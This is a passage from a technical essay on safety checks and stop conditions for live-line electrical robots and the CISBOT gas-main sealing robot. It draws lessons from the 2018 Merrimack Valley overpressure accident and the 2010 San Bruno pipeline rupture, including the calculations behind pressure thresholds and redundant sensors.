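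Before a robot connects a branch, the supervisor confirms that the branch carries no load. The switch on the customers' side must be open and tagged to forbid closing it. If the switch were closed, current would flow as soon as the branch touched the main wire, and an arc would burn at the unfinished joint.

The crew also needs a work permit, and the person who issues it may not supervise the same job. The supervisor must get permission from whoever is responsible for the line before starting work, and report back when it ends. If the line goes dead during the work, the crew must still treat it as live, and nobody may switch it back on without first contacting the supervisor.

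The table shows who or what makes each check in the autonomous version of the job.

| Check | Limit | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | No rain, snow, hail or lightning; advice against humidity above 95% or wind above force 5 | Crew, with instruments |
| Permission | Signed permit and leave to start | Paperwork |
| Place | Correct line name and pole number | Supervisor |
| Branch off load | Load-side switch open and tagged | Supervisor |
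| Present insulation | At least 700 megohms | Crew, with a tester |
| Yearly insulation test | Within the past year | Paperwork |
| Battery | At least 20%, and enough for the job | Robot raises an alarm, operator decides |
| Joints, tools and brakes | Self-test passed | Robot, with the operator watching |
| Clearance | 0.1 m for the arm, 0.2 m for the boom | Operator, by watching |
| Speed | Arm up to 0.2 m/s, platform up to 0.5 m/s | Robot for the arm, operator for the platform |
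| Live or neutral | Reading on the bare wire | Robot |
| Move to another phase | Supervisor's leave | Supervisor |

Neither draft requires a link between the supervisor's checks and the robot's software. If the supervisor forgot to look at the switch, the robot would strip and clamp as usual. The switch must be open before work starts, but the robot has no data on it, and under the general rule missing data should count as a failed check. A simple remedy would be a terminal that keeps the arm locked until someone has entered the result of each check.

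The robot could check the weather itself. In the technical draft's communication test, it sends temperature, humidity and wind speed to the operator's terminal, but no clause requires it to stop when those readings pass a limit.

### Connecting one branch

A branch has four wires, and the autonomous procedure goes as follows.

1. The operator places the robot under the main wires, close to the branch, and starts the program that locates the clamping point.
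2. The arm takes the stripping tool, removes the insulation from a short length of main wire and puts the tool back.
3. The arm touches the bare metal with a voltage tester, and the robot records which main wires are live and which is neutral.
4. The robot finds the branch's neutral wire, lifts it to the main neutral with the clamp tool and tightens the clamp.
5. The supervisor gives leave to move on. With the arm folded, the operator drives the platform to the next wire.
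6. The robot connects the three live wires in the same way, usually starting with the farthest.
7. The arm folds, the platform comes down, and the supervisor inspects the work and reports that it has ended.

The technical draft allows five minutes to strip each wire and five to connect it, so four wires may take 40 minutes, plus the time to move between them. The weather readings taken before the job could be nearly an hour old by the time the last clamp is fitted.

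The supervisor's permission in step 5 covers only one move, and the robot must pause for it before travelling between live wires.

Connecting the neutral first protects customers' appliances. If a branch has its three phases but no neutral, appliances on different phases are connected in series across 400 volts, and some receive far more voltage than they can withstand. The open switch already prevents this, so the order matters only if the switch turns out to be closed.

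Step 3 depends on one tester. If it reads zero on a live wire, the robot would take that wire for the neutral and put about 230 volts on every customer's neutral. The collaborative procedure could catch this error, because the robot strips and tests all four main wires before it connects any. A healthy line gives three live readings and one dead one, so the job should stop if the readings show any other pattern. The autonomous procedure does not make clear whether the robot tests all four first.

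Even a correct voltage test does not distinguish one phase from another. If the robot swaps two phases, every check in the table passes, but the customers' three-phase motors run backwards. In the switch-box procedure, an electrician on the ground compares the phases before closing the switch, but the branch procedure has no such step.

As with the flange bolt, the robot has only an indirect measure of the clamp's clamping force. The technical draft describes an impact driver with an adjustable running time, which is an even poorer guide to clamping force than torque. A loose clamp heats up under load. For earthing rings, which crews later use to attach portable earths, the robot turns a special nut until it shears off, under the operating rules. The nut limits the torque mechanically, and the visible break shows that the tool reached that limit.

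### Clearance and reaction time

Bare metal on the arm must stay at least 0.1 metres from the neighbouring wires, the pole and its crossarm. Metal on the moving boom must stay 0.2 metres from live parts. Where the arm cannot keep the required distance, the neighbouring parts must be covered with insulation. Under the rules, an autonomous robot should fit these covers itself, but the main equipment list for the autonomous branch connection includes no covers. The list also includes no insulation tester, although the main text requires the 700-megohm test for both ways of working.

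Under the rules, the operator watches the clearances, but a person reacts too slowly to enforce them. At 0.2 metres per second, the arm moves 0.1 metres in the roughly half a second an alert operator needs to notice a problem and press a button. Under the technical draft, the robot's own stop may take no more than 100 milliseconds, or 20 millimetres of travel at full speed. The draft also allows a locating error of 20 millimetres, which leaves 60 millimetres for bucket sway in the worst case. That is enough only if the robot itself measures the distance and triggers the stop.

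The robot's controller also has to enforce the speed limit. The technical draft lists joints that turn at up to 120 degrees per second and an arm that reaches at least 1.2 metres. One joint turning at that speed would swing the tip of the extended arm at about 2.5 metres per second, more than twelve times the limit.

### When stopping is dangerous

If a robot halts when something goes wrong on a live line, it may be left holding the wire. The bucket sways on its boom and the wire moves in the wind, so a rigid arm between them pulls on the wire. The tool stays at the wire's voltage, separated from earth only by the insulation on the robot and the truck. A sudden shower makes that insulation less effective while the robot waits.

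The operating rules therefore give two responses to a sudden change in the weather. If the robot is touching the wire, the operator presses pause, manually steers the tool off the wire, folds the arm and lowers the bucket to put a rain cover on the robot. If the robot is not touching the wire, the operator presses the emergency stop, then switches to manual control and folds the arm. The rules do not give a reason for the difference, but a likely one is that an emergency stop stays locked until somebody releases it, which would delay moving the tool off the wire.

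If the robot touches something at a different voltage, such as a second phase or the crossarm, the operator has to press the emergency stop at once and only then back the arm away, because further movement could spread a short circuit. The operator therefore has to know what the robot is touching before choosing a button, but may have only a camera image to judge by. The controller already records the current step and tool, so it could select the response itself, but the draft leaves the choice to the operator.

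Three faults are harder, because the robot may be unable to withdraw at all.

If a tool will not release the wire, the crew first tries to force it off. If that fails, someone opens the quick coupling between the tool and the arm so that the arm can fold without the tool. The tool stays on the wire until electricians remove it by ordinary live-line work or the company switches the line off. For this case, the technical draft requires every tool to have a mechanical release that a person can work by hand or with an insulated pole.

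If the robot loses communications, the crew restarts the link several times. If the link comes back, the operator folds the arm. If it does not, someone judges whether the robot can leave its position and withdraws it manually. The technical draft adds a safeguard that works without the link. After a long loss of contact, the tool resets itself so that the robot can get clear. The draft does not define "long". If the delay is too short, the tool could release the wire during a brief dropout, and if it is too long, the wire could stay caught as the weather worsens.

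In a failure, a tool that grips a fixed wire can let go, but one that carries a loose object should hold on. The technical draft requires the grippers for insulators and surge arresters to keep their hold when the power fails. But it also requires every tool to reset when communications are lost, and it doesn't specify what the reset does. If the reset opens a gripper, the robot could drop an insulator into the street. The operating rules limit the harm by forbidding anyone to stand under the robot.

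If a collaborative robot loses power, the electrician in the bucket frees the tool with an insulated pole. An autonomous robot has nobody beside it, so the crew has to bring a second bucket truck or send someone up the utility pole. The two-person crew has no second truck, and it has no spare climber because the supervisor may not leave the post or take on other duties. The main equipment list also omits the insulated pole. The robot stays on the live wire until help arrives. The rules allow the line to be switched off when a tool jams, which would be a sensible fallback here too.

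The draft operating rules describe an emergency stop that cuts the drive power and locks the arm in position. The technical draft instead requires the robot to stop without losing power. This is better for a robot touching the wire, because the operator can release the lock and drive the tool off.

Under the technical draft, the arm does lose power in one case, when the truck tilts past a set angle, for example 3 degrees. An alarm also sounds. Stopping the arm makes sense while it is free, since its weight could help tip the truck. But if the tool is gripping the wire, the tilting truck drags the wire with it. Opening the tool before cutting the power would be safer.

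For minor faults, the operating rules also require the crew to stop, bring in a spare tool or arm, and resume work within 15 minutes. This deadline encourages people to restart before they have found the cause.

### Jumpers at 220 kilovolts

The society's 2026 consultation draft, *变电站带电拆接引流导线机器人通用技术条件*, covers robots that connect and disconnect jumpers, the flexible conductors that link busbars to equipment in substations. The working platform bonds to the live busbar instead of being insulated from it, so both are at the same voltage and hardly any current flows between them. An insulated boom at least three metres long separates the platform from the ground.

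The weather range is narrower than at 0.4 kilovolts. The robot must work at up to 65 percent humidity and in wind below 3.3 metres per second, a light breeze. These figures, like the 80 percent in the 0.4-kilovolt technical draft, are requirements for the maker and do not by themselves forbid a crew to use the robot outside that range.

The draft requires the robot to make a protective stop immediately if it loses power unexpectedly, whether or not it is touching the busbar. If it stops with the jumper a few centimetres from the busbar, an arc could keep burning across the gap. The draft requires a device that puts out the arc as the jumper touches or leaves the busbar, but it does not require the device to work without power. It also contains no rescue procedure, though one may come later in separate operating rules, since the draft is a specification for the machine.

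According to the explanatory note, the drafters tested a prototype's stability, height and performance on slopes, and its boom withstood 450 kilovolts for a minute. The note includes no test of the arc suppression or the bond to the busbar. Trials in working substations were still to come.

### Electric fields and the controller

Every check the robot makes depends on electronics that must work close to a high-voltage conductor. Lei, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation analysis of electromagnetic protection for control box of live working robot*, list broken communications, delayed signals and control system crashes as problems on lines of 110 kilovolts and above. Interference can also distort sensor data, which is harder to handle than a crash because a distorted reading can pass a check.

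The researchers simulated a robot on a 110-kilovolt line and found a field of up to 520 kilovolts per metre at its surface. Their target inside the control box was 4 kilovolts per metre. The shielding that this requires, in decibels, is

$$SE = 20\log_{10}\frac{E_0}{E_i} = 20\log_{10}\frac{520}{4} \approx 42.3,$$

where $E_0$ is the field outside the box and $E_i$ the field inside. In other words, the box has to weaken the field 130 times. A sealed metal box does this easily, but the electronics need cooling, and every ventilation hole lets in some interference. With the same total open area, round holes leaked less than long slots, and many small holes leaked less than one large one. The final design, an aluminium box with two rows of short slots, brought the simulated field down to about 1.7 kilovolts per metre.

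The result is encouraging but indirect. No standard for live-line robots existed, so Lei and colleagues took their target from China's limit for public exposure to electric fields. The result therefore does not show at what field strength a controller fails. They also compared the hole shapes at radio frequencies of 0.8 to 2 gigahertz, whereas the line runs at 50 hertz, so that comparison is relevant to radio interference but is of little use for judging the effect of the line's own field.

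At 0.4 kilovolts the steady field is far weaker, and the greater threat is an arc or spark at the tool. The operator most needs the emergency stop during an arc, but the stop command may have to travel over the same wireless link that the arc disturbs. The arc could then both cause the emergency and disable the response to it, a common-cause failure.

The draft operating rules for 0.4-kilovolt lines require an autonomous robot to keep its functions, communications and power supply working during an arc. In the technical draft's arc-resistance test, engineers put 45 kilovolts on a dummy wire, move the tool towards it in 10-millimetre steps until they touch, and then draw it back. They do this three times, and the robot must not fail or stop at any point. The truck also has ground-level controls, including an emergency stop, that override the robot's commands. The crew can use them to lower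 the platform even if the robot no longer responds, provided that the tool has let go of the wire.

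## A robot that seals joints inside gas mains in service

CISBOT, short for Cast Iron Joint Sealing Robot, crawls through a gas main while gas is flowing, drills into each joint and injects sealant. Its operators can see the work only through its cameras, and the gas around the robot can burn if enough air mixes with it.

Old cast-iron mains consist of segments 12 to 20 feet long, each fitted into the widened end of the next. NETL's *Sealing Large-Diameter Cast-Iron Pipe Joints Under Live Conditions*, an early assessment for the US Department of Energy, explains why these joints leak. Workers packed the gap with jute, a plant fibre, and closed it with lead or cement. The manufactured gas of the time was damp and kept the jute soft, but natural gas is dry, so the jute shrinks and cracks.

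### The record

ULC Technologies, an American company formerly called ULC Robotics, developed CISBOT and operates it for gas companies. The robot went into service in 2009. In its first 14 years it sealed 50,000 joints along 183 kilometres of main, 33,000 of them in the United Kingdom, according to The Construction Index. SGN, the gas network for Scotland and southern England, was the first British company to use it, in October 2013. The robot had sealed more than 15,500 joints for SGN by 2020, according to the company's *Celebrating seven years of CISBOT* (2020).

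ULC Technologies (2024) gives the latest running total, more than 130 miles (209 kilometres) of main, which would be about 57,000 joints at the earlier spacing. There is no published total for 2025 or 2026, but the robot is still in use. *Energy Innovation Basecamp 2025 Problem Statement EIP136* (Robertson, 2025) lists it among the repair methods of Cadent, Britain's largest gas distributor, and ULC's owner, SPX Technologies, still offers the service on its page *ULC Technologies*. American companies use it less. *Erase and Replace*, an April 2026 article by Based Rates that criticises gas companies' spending, estimates that American companies have dealt with about 99 percent of their ageing pipe by replacing it.

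The work is slow and steady, at about 30 joints a week. Cadent's *Using robotic technology to upgrade gas pipes* reports 357 joints sealed in 12 weeks under Oxford Street and more than 1,300 in 44 weeks around Sloane Square. These totals do not show how many joints leaked again or how many jobs a crew had to break off, so they are better evidence that the method is practical than that it is safe.

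### Getting into a live main

Natural gas burns only when it makes up roughly 5 to 15 percent of its mixture with air. A main in service contains no air, so a spark from a motor or a drill will not ignite the gas. The danger of ignition is at the entry point, where gas and air can mix.

The crew first has to drill a hole in a pipe full of gas. Con Edison's *CISBOT*, a set of slides from the New York utility, describes the procedure for a version of the robot built for 6-inch mains. The utility digs down to the main and installs a fitting that keeps gas out of the excavation during drilling. The drill cuts through the iron at an angle in less than five minutes, and a second bit catches the cut disc, which could otherwise fall into the main and get in the robot's way.

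*Innovative robot services from ULC avoid breaking ground* (Demaitre, 2016) gives an eyewitness account of the next stage in Boston. The crew loaded the robot, which weighs about 100 pounds, into a vertical launch tube and bolted the tube to a custom seal. The tube was then part of the barrier between the gas and the street, so a badly seated seal would let gas into the excavation where the crew was standing.

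The crew then pumped nitrogen into the tube to remove the oxygen. Without this step, opening the tube to the main would mix gas with a tubeful of air, right next to a robot full of electrical parts. If the nitrogen mixes thoroughly with the air, the percentage of oxygen left after $n$ tube volumes of nitrogen is about

$$O(n) = 20.9\,e^{-n}.$$

One tube volume of nitrogen leaves 7.7 percent oxygen, and three leave 1 percent. Below about 12 percent oxygen, methane cannot burn at any concentration, so one volume would be enough in theory. But air can stay trapped in corners of a tube with a robot folded inside it, which is a reason to use several volumes and to measure the oxygen where the nitrogen comes out. Demaitre does not mention such a measurement. Without it, the start condition would be met once the crew had pumped in nitrogen, even if too much oxygen remained.

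A 15-minute pressure test followed. The crew raises the pressure in the closed tube and watches for a fall, which would reveal a leak in the bolted joint. Demaitre does not give the pressure or the pass mark, but such a test is sensitive. If the tube holds 200 litres, a loss of only 0.2 litres lowers the pressure by about 1 millibar, roughly a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. Over 15 minutes, that is a leak of less than a litre an hour. However, if the sun warms the tube by 1°C during the test, the pressure rises by more than 3.5 millibars, which hides a small leak.

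The crew lowered the robot into the main on its tether only after that. The tether carries power, control signals, compressed air and sealant, according to ENR's *Joint Filling Robot Is Game Changer for Gas Utilities* (2018). The robot therefore needs no battery or radio link through iron and soil, and the crew can probably use the tether to drag it back if its motors fail. But NETL reports that debris in the mains cut the tethers of early machines.

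Boston requires crews to take the tube down every night. The hazard therefore returns each evening, when the crew is about to open a tube full of gas to the air. They must purge it again before loosening any bolts.

### Drilling and injecting

CISBOT's tool head limits the robot to a few actions. In Con Edison's 6-inch version, the head has arms that lock it in place, a 3/16-inch (4.8-millimetre) drill, a cutter that widens the mouth of the hole, and a nozzle. It has no saw or gripper. The operator steers it to a joint using pointer lights, locks the arms, and drills through the iron into the jute.

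The robot can still drill in the wrong place. A hole beside a joint leads into packing that the sealant will fill, but a hole half a metre further along goes through the pipe wall into the soil. Drilling may therefore start only when the drill is lined up with the joint, which the operators judge from the camera images. Debris that the robot pushes ahead of it can cover the lens, another problem that NETL lists for early machines.

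The sealant hardens where it touches metal and no oxygen is present. Peristaltic pumps, which move a fluid by squeezing a flexible tube, deliver a set amount of it, and Con Edison describes them as controlled for both pressure and flow. High pressure with little flow suggests a blocked nozzle or sealant that has hardened too early. High flow at low pressure suggests that the sealant is running into an empty space, which some joints have because much of their jute has broken away. Con Edison does not say whether the pumps stop in either case.

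Injecting the right dose of sealant does not prove that the joint is tight, because the pump measures only what leaves the nozzle, and the jute may have soaked up the sealant unevenly. A crew that digs up a joint and encases it from outside can brush on soapy water and look for bubbles. A developer of a rival robot, which fitted steel sleeves inside the pipe, had a better test in the laboratory. Engineers capped the ends of the repaired joints and pressurised them, and found no leaks, according to NETL's project summary, *Sealing Large Diameter Cast Iron Pipe Joints under Live Conditions*. Nobody can cap a main that is supplying customers, so a CISBOT crew has to look for escaping gas at street level after the sealant has cured, which takes about 24 hours.

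Two people control the robot from a truck while watching six cameras. In Boston they also worked through a paper checklist, which, like the supervisor's checks on live lines, cannot stop the machine. Demaitre's crew leader, Jay Fabian, said that more of the process could be digital, but that the main task was to stay focused and patient through days that ran from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m.

Human observers notice things that no designer would have listed. Fabian's company has found a shoe, Prohibition-era papers and, in a main in south London, a Second World War bomb, none of which would have caused an abnormal gas-pressure reading.

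### What a pressure stop would do

None of the published descriptions of CISBOT mentions an automatic stop linked to the pressure in the main, though the robot may have one. Demaitre and ENR describe what the operators see. Con Edison lists the control electronics, but the pressure control on its list is for the sealant pumps. As far as these documents show, the two people in the truck decide whether to stop the robot.

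"Halt on a pressure anomaly" sounds like a complete instruction, but someone has to put numbers to it. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the main normally runs at 30 millibars above the air outside, and the robot halts if the measured pressure $\hat p$ leaves the range from 25 to 35 millibars or changes by more than 1 millibar per second:

$$\hat p < 25 \;\lor\; \hat p > 35 \;\lor\; \left|\frac{\Delta \hat p}{\Delta t}\right| > 1.$$

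The gauge has to be on the same main as the robot, since a gauge on another pipe could stay steady while the pressure in the robot's main falls. If that pressure starts 5 millibars above the lower limit and falls at a constant $r$ millibars per second, it reaches the limit after $5/r$ seconds.

If the pressure falls by 0.05 millibars per second, one-twentieth of the rate that triggers the rate rule, it takes 100 seconds to reach the 25-millibar limit. An operator could begin a new hole in that time. If a fall this slow levels off at 26 millibars, it never triggers a stop.

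The rate rule is also less useful than it appears. It gains at most five seconds, because any fall fast enough to trigger it would reach the lower limit within that time anyway. It also causes false halts. If readings scatter by 0.2 millibars (one standard deviation) and the controller compares readings one second apart, scatter alone will exceed the limit more than 15 times in a 12-hour day. Comparing readings two seconds apart removes practically all of these false halts but uses up one or two of the five seconds.

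A tighter band would help detect the slow fall, but it could also cause false halts because the pressure in a main changes with demand. Suppose the pressure varies around 30 millibars with a standard deviation of 1.5 millibars and takes a new, independent value every ten minutes. A 12-hour day then has 72 chances for a false halt.

| Band (millibars) | Time to catch the slow fall | False halts |
|---|---|---|
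| 25 to 35 | 100 seconds | One in 16 days |
| 26 to 34 | 80 seconds | One in 2 days |
| 27 to 33 | 60 seconds | 3 a day |
| 28 to 32 | 40 seconds | 13 a day |

Saving 40 seconds raises false halts from one every 16 days to three a day, in a job where five joints is a good day's work. A crew that sees three a day will soon restart without investigating, as electricians do with an interlock that blocks safe operations.

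It works better to add a second rule that measures the pressure drop over a longer period. If the robot also halts when the pressure drops 2 millibars within a minute, it detects the slow fall after 40 seconds. Demand that shifts over ten minutes will seldom move the pressure that far in one minute. A fall slower than 2 millibars a minute does not trigger this rule, but it takes at least 150 seconds to reach 25 millibars.

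Gas companies also change the pressure on purpose. SGN's *Innovation Annual Summary 2025/26* (2026) reports the first live trials, in 2025 and 2026, of the company's Intelligent Gas Grid, which adjusts the pressure in low-pressure mains and monitors them in real time for anomalies. If the company lowers a main to 24 millibars on a quiet night, a robot with a fixed pressure band halts unnecessarily. The control room has to send the robot the pressure it has chosen so that the band can follow it.

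A pressure stop would do almost nothing about the robot's own worst mistake, which is drilling through bare pipe wall. At 30 millibars, a 3/16-inch hole in the wall leaks at most about one litre of gas a second. The 675 metres of 24-inch main that Cadent repaired under the Strand hold about 200 cubic metres. Even with both ends closed, the pressure would take about 16 minutes to drop from 30 to 25 millibars, and with the supply connected it would hardly drop at all. Tiny leaks are detectable in the launch tube because it is small and sealed, unlike a main in service. The pressure rule guards against trouble elsewhere in the network, such as a failed regulator or a burst pipe, and the position check before drilling guards against a misplaced hole.

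### What a halt leaves behind

Halting the robot stops its motors, but the effect on the main depends on which step the robot had reached. None of the published accounts gives a procedure for handling a halt, so the responses suggested here are based on how the machine works.

Until drilling starts, the joint is unchanged and the crew can withdraw the robot. A robot waiting in a narrow main obstructs the flow of gas. ENR gives the robot's diameter as 12 inches and the smallest pipe's as 16, so the robot can block up to 56 percent of the cross-section. In a 36-inch main it blocks 11 percent. If the pressure is falling because customers are drawing more gas, a robot parked in a narrow pipe makes the shortage worse, and the safe choice is to withdraw it.

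If the robot halts after drilling a hole but before filling it with sealant, it leaves a new opening from the main into the jute of a joint that may already have been leaking. The lead or cement plug still keeps gas from pouring out, but the path to the street is shorter. If the robot withdraws, an operator later has to find the 5-millimetre hole by camera. It is usually better to finish the joint before stopping. If the crew has to withdraw at once, it should record the hole's position as an open defect, with a deadline for sealing it.

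Injection is the most awkward time for the robot to halt, because part of the jute is wet, part is dry, and the sealant is starting to harden against the iron. If the pause is long, the hardened sealant may block the rest of the dose, or the nozzle may stick in the hole and trap the robot. The controller should complete the dose, which the pumps have already measured, and then pull back the nozzle. If the nozzle is blocked, the pump should stop, because pushing harder could burst the sealant line inside the main, but the controller should still pull back the nozzle.

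The robot also should not stop partway through the entry hole. The crew cannot close the main with the robot in the hole, and in Boston the tube cannot stay up overnight. The robot should keep moving until it is entirely in the tube or entirely in the main.

The last vulnerable period comes after the robot has left, while the sealant cures. Curing takes about a day, and by then the crew may have finished another four or five joints. An overnight pressure surge could push gas through the soft sealant and open a channel, and halting the robot would not prevent this. The crew can respond only afterwards, by comparing the main's overnight pressure record with the list of joints that were still curing and retesting those joints.

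## Two gas accidents that began with misleading pressure readings

A pressure stop protects a gas main only if its gauge measures the pressure in that main. In Massachusetts in 2018 and in California in 2010, automatic equipment responded correctly to a signal that did not reflect the pressure in the pipe at risk, and nine people died in total. Neither accident involved a robot, but a robot's start and stop conditions depend on the same kinds of gauges, wiring and records. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates pipeline accidents, examined both accidents in detail.

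### Merrimack Valley, 2018

Columbia Gas of Massachusetts supplied the city of Lawrence and the neighbouring towns of Andover and North Andover through a low-pressure network from the early 1900s. The mains carried gas at the pressure that stoves and boilers use, about 30 millibars, so the houses had no pressure regulators of their own. They depended on 14 regulator stations, which took in gas at about 75 pounds per square inch (psi), or 5.2 bar, more than 170 times the pressure in the mains.

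A regulator is a valve that adjusts itself to keep the pressure downstream of it steady. It measures that pressure through a sensing line, a thin tube that runs back to it from the main. In simplified form, its opening is

$$u = k\,(p_0 - p_s),$$

where $p_s$ is the pressure in the sensing line, $p_0$ the pressure at which the valve shuts completely and $k$ its sensitivity. The valve cannot open further than its full width. Normally $p_s$ equals the pressure $p$ in the live main, so a rise in $p$ closes the valve and a fall opens it.

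The company was replacing a cast-iron main under South Union Street in Lawrence with a plastic one. It laid the plastic main in 2016 and connected it to the network, so the two mains were at the same pressure. The sensing lines of the Winthrop Avenue regulator station still ran to the cast-iron main, but the pressure they measured was correct for both mains.

On 13 September 2018, shortly before 4 p.m., a crew half a mile from the station closed the valves on a bypass pipe between the two mains and cut the pipe. The cast-iron main no longer had a supply, so $p_s$ fell regardless of $p$. The regulators opened fully and sent high-pressure gas into the live network. Within minutes the crew saw the gauge on the plastic main climb too high, and a fitting blew off into a worker's hand.

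The station had two regulators in series, a "worker" that controlled the pressure and a "monitor" that should have taken over if the worker failed and let too much gas through. Each had its own sensing line, but both lines ran to the cast-iron main, so both regulators measured the same falling pressure and opened together. The NTSB's final report, *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), calls this a common mode failure, also known as a common-cause failure. Tests after the accident found nothing wrong with either regulator.

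The station also complied with the rules. The American engineering code for gas piping requires that damage to one sensing line not disable both regulators. Two separate tubes protect against a digger breaking one of them, but not against a crew isolating the pipe to which both are attached.

The crew also checked the pressure, and before removing the bypass they told a Columbia Gas supervisor that the whole low-pressure network was in its normal range. That start condition was true when they checked it, but the approved next step, removing the bypass, made it false. More often, the risk in a time-of-check gap is that an outside event will change conditions between the check and the action.

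Most of the damage came from fires that gas appliances started, and several homes exploded. The fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings. An 18-year-old man died when a chimney fell on the vehicle he was sitting in, and 22 people went to hospital. Officials asked more than 50,000 people to leave their homes. The company shut off gas to 10,894 customers and took three months to restore it to most of them.

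### What the plans left out

The NTSB found that the crew had followed its instructions. Columbia Gas had prepared a work package, with drawings and procedures, for each planned activity, but none for moving the Winthrop Avenue sensing lines to the plastic main. The engineer who planned the job relied mostly on the company's digital map, which did not show sensing lines, although paper records in the Lawrence office did. The department that maintained the regulators knew where many of the lines were, but its signature on the project reviews was optional, and nobody from that department signed.

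Some employees knew the lines had to be moved. In October 2016 the construction leader mentioned this in an email to the regulator department, and three months later he signed a project review that included no work order for moving them. City paving restrictions then held up the project for more than a year, and almost all of its staff changed. NiSource, the parent company, listed the delay as a contributing factor. The NTSB disagreed, because the same work order would have caused the same accident two years earlier.

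In a 2015 notice, NiSource warned staff that a regulator would open, perhaps with catastrophic results, if its sensing line broke or became isolated. The notice required crews to consult the regulator department before digging within 25 feet of a station, but the crew on South Union Street was more than 2,000 feet away. Distance is a good guide to the risk of hitting a sensing line with a digger, but it is irrelevant when a crew disconnects the main at the far end of the street.

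A very similar accident had happened in El Paso, Texas, in 1977. A gas company isolated a length of cast-iron main that had sensing lines attached. The regulators opened and overpressured the lines of more than 750 customers, but nobody died.

After the Merrimack Valley accident, NiSource located and mapped the sensing lines at all 2,072 of its low-pressure regulator runs. It began installing automatic pressure controls and remote monitoring on all its low-pressure networks, and it now requires a written plan for each connection to a live main. The rebuilt network in the valley runs at high pressure, with a regulator at each customer's meter, so a fault at one station is very unlikely to affect many homes.

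National rules have changed more slowly. The NTSB asked the federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), to require protection that no single error or equipment failure can defeat. PHMSA published a proposal in August 2023, and its advisory committee backed it, with conditions, in May 2026, according to a webinar summary by the training company ITS (2026). The rule was still not final in September 2026, and an executive of the American Public Gas Association expected it in the second quarter of 2027. The rule would require at least two methods of overpressure protection, plus remote monitoring, at any low-pressure station that a company builds, replaces or relocates. EWN's *The Distribution Rule Advances* says the proposal also covers stations that companies change in other ways. Winthrop Avenue already had two regulators, so a second method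 would help only if it takes its reading from a different place.

### San Bruno, 2010

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) controlled the gas supply to San Francisco and the peninsula south of it from its Milpitas Terminal. On 9 September 2010, during electrical work there, a power supply that should have delivered 24 volts dropped to about 7. A regulating valve on Line 132, a 30-inch pipeline, lost its control signal and opened fully, as designed, according to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* (2010). The *Factual Background* by the CPUC, the state's utility regulator, traces the problem to a short circuit at 5:21 p.m. that cut power to devices that measure pressure. No gauge had detected low pressure, but when the control system lost its data, the valves moved as they would have if the pipe had needed more gas.

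The general rule for robots treats missing data as a failed check, but it does not specify what the equipment should do next. Closing a valve protects the pipe but cuts off gas to customers. Milpitas supplied all the gas used in San Francisco and on the peninsula, which may be why the valves opened. The technician on site had not received a plan for this situation. He phoned the control room at 3:36 and 4:03 p.m. to ask what would happen to the equipment, including whether the valves on the incoming lines would close if they failed. This account comes from the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter sent to PG&E after the investigation.

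The workers at the terminal did not notice that the valves had opened until a control-room operator told them at 5:25 p.m. Staff then tried to lower the pressure, first by reducing the set points of the terminal's backup valves, called monitor valves, and then by reducing the pressure upstream. PG&E accepts in its *Stipulations of Fact* (2012) that the pressure reached 396 psi at Milpitas, where staff measured it by hand, and 386 psi near where the pipe later broke. The allowed maximum was 400 psi (27.6 bar). At 6:11 p.m. a welded seam burst in San Bruno, and the gas caught fire. Eight people died, 58 were injured and 38 homes burned down. PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the gas.

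A stop condition set at the allowed maximum would never have triggered. The limit itself was wrong, because PG&E's records described a different pipe.

### A pipe that existed only on paper

PG&E's drawings listed the burst section as seamless steel pipe of grade X42, with a wall 0.375 inches thick. Grade X42 means that the steel begins to stretch permanently at a stress of 42,000 psi. The stress that gas pressure $P$ causes around a pipe of diameter $D$ and wall thickness $t$ is

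$$\sigma = \frac{PD}{2t} = \frac{400 \times 30}{2 \times 0.375} = 16{,}000\ \text{psi}.$$

According to the records, the steel was carrying only 38 percent of its rated stress at the maximum allowed pressure, so anyone checking the calculation would have found a comfortable margin.

The real section consisted of five pieces, some only about 4 feet long, with lengthwise welds of several types. Some seams were welded on only one side. A weld that joins just part of the wall leaves less steel to carry the load, and a crack can start at its edge. Investigators could not establish who had made some of the pieces, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* of January 2011. In a speech quoted in the CPUC's *NTSB Finding of Inaccurate PG&E Recordkeeping*, the NTSB's chair said that "even a layperson could see the patchwork of welds". PG&E's digital map still listed the section as seamless on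 the day it burst.

The 400 psi limit did not come from a strength test either. Since 1970, federal rules have required companies building pipelines in populated areas to fill them with water and raise the pressure to 1.5 times the intended maximum, which would have been 600 psi for this line. Older lines were exempt, and their owners could use the highest operating pressure recorded between 1965 and 1970 as the limit. The NTSB concluded that a water test would probably have exposed the bad pipe, and told PHMSA so in another *Safety Recommendation* that September (2011).

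PG&E also raised the pressure at Milpitas to 400 psi in 2003 and again in 2008. Under the rules, this allowed the company to keep treating manufacturing defects in the line as stable and to avoid inspecting the seams. The line survived the 2008 increase but burst two years later at 386 psi. The NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* attributes the failure at a lower pressure to a weld flaw that had grown over time. A pressure that a pipe once survived is a poor limit if the pipe has weakened since. Similarly, a robot could apply too much force to a bridge if its force limit is based on an outdated estimate of the bridge's strength.

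### What a second sensor is worth

A false low reading is most dangerous when a low reading is what allows work to start. A robot that may tighten a flange bolt only while the gauge reads zero could start work on a pressurized pipe if the gauge was on an abandoned pipe or had lost power, and its stop condition would never trigger. A rule that sets a minimum pressure, like the pressure band for a robot in a gas main, would stop the robot in both cases.

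The obvious remedy is a second gauge. Suppose each gauge fails once in 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion when the check has to work. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 1,000 × 1,000, or once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each gauge's failures have a cause that disables the other gauge as well. Write $q$ for the failure rate of one gauge and $\beta$ for the shared fraction. The chance that both fail is approximately

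$$P_{\text{both}} = \big((1-\beta)\,q\big)^2 + \beta q = 0.0009^2 + 0.0001 \approx 0.000101,$$

or about once in 10,000. Shared failures make up more than 99 percent of that total. exida, a company that specialises in safety equipment, uses a formula with the same two parts, one for the redundant pair and one that treats the shared causes as a single channel.

| Arrangement | Share of failures in common | All gauges fail together |
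|---|---|---|
| One gauge | – | Once in 1,000 |
| Two gauges | None | Once in 1,000,000 |
| Two gauges | 1% | Once in about 91,000 |
| Two gauges | 10% | Once in about 10,000 |
| Three gauges | 10%, affecting all three | Once in about 10,000 |
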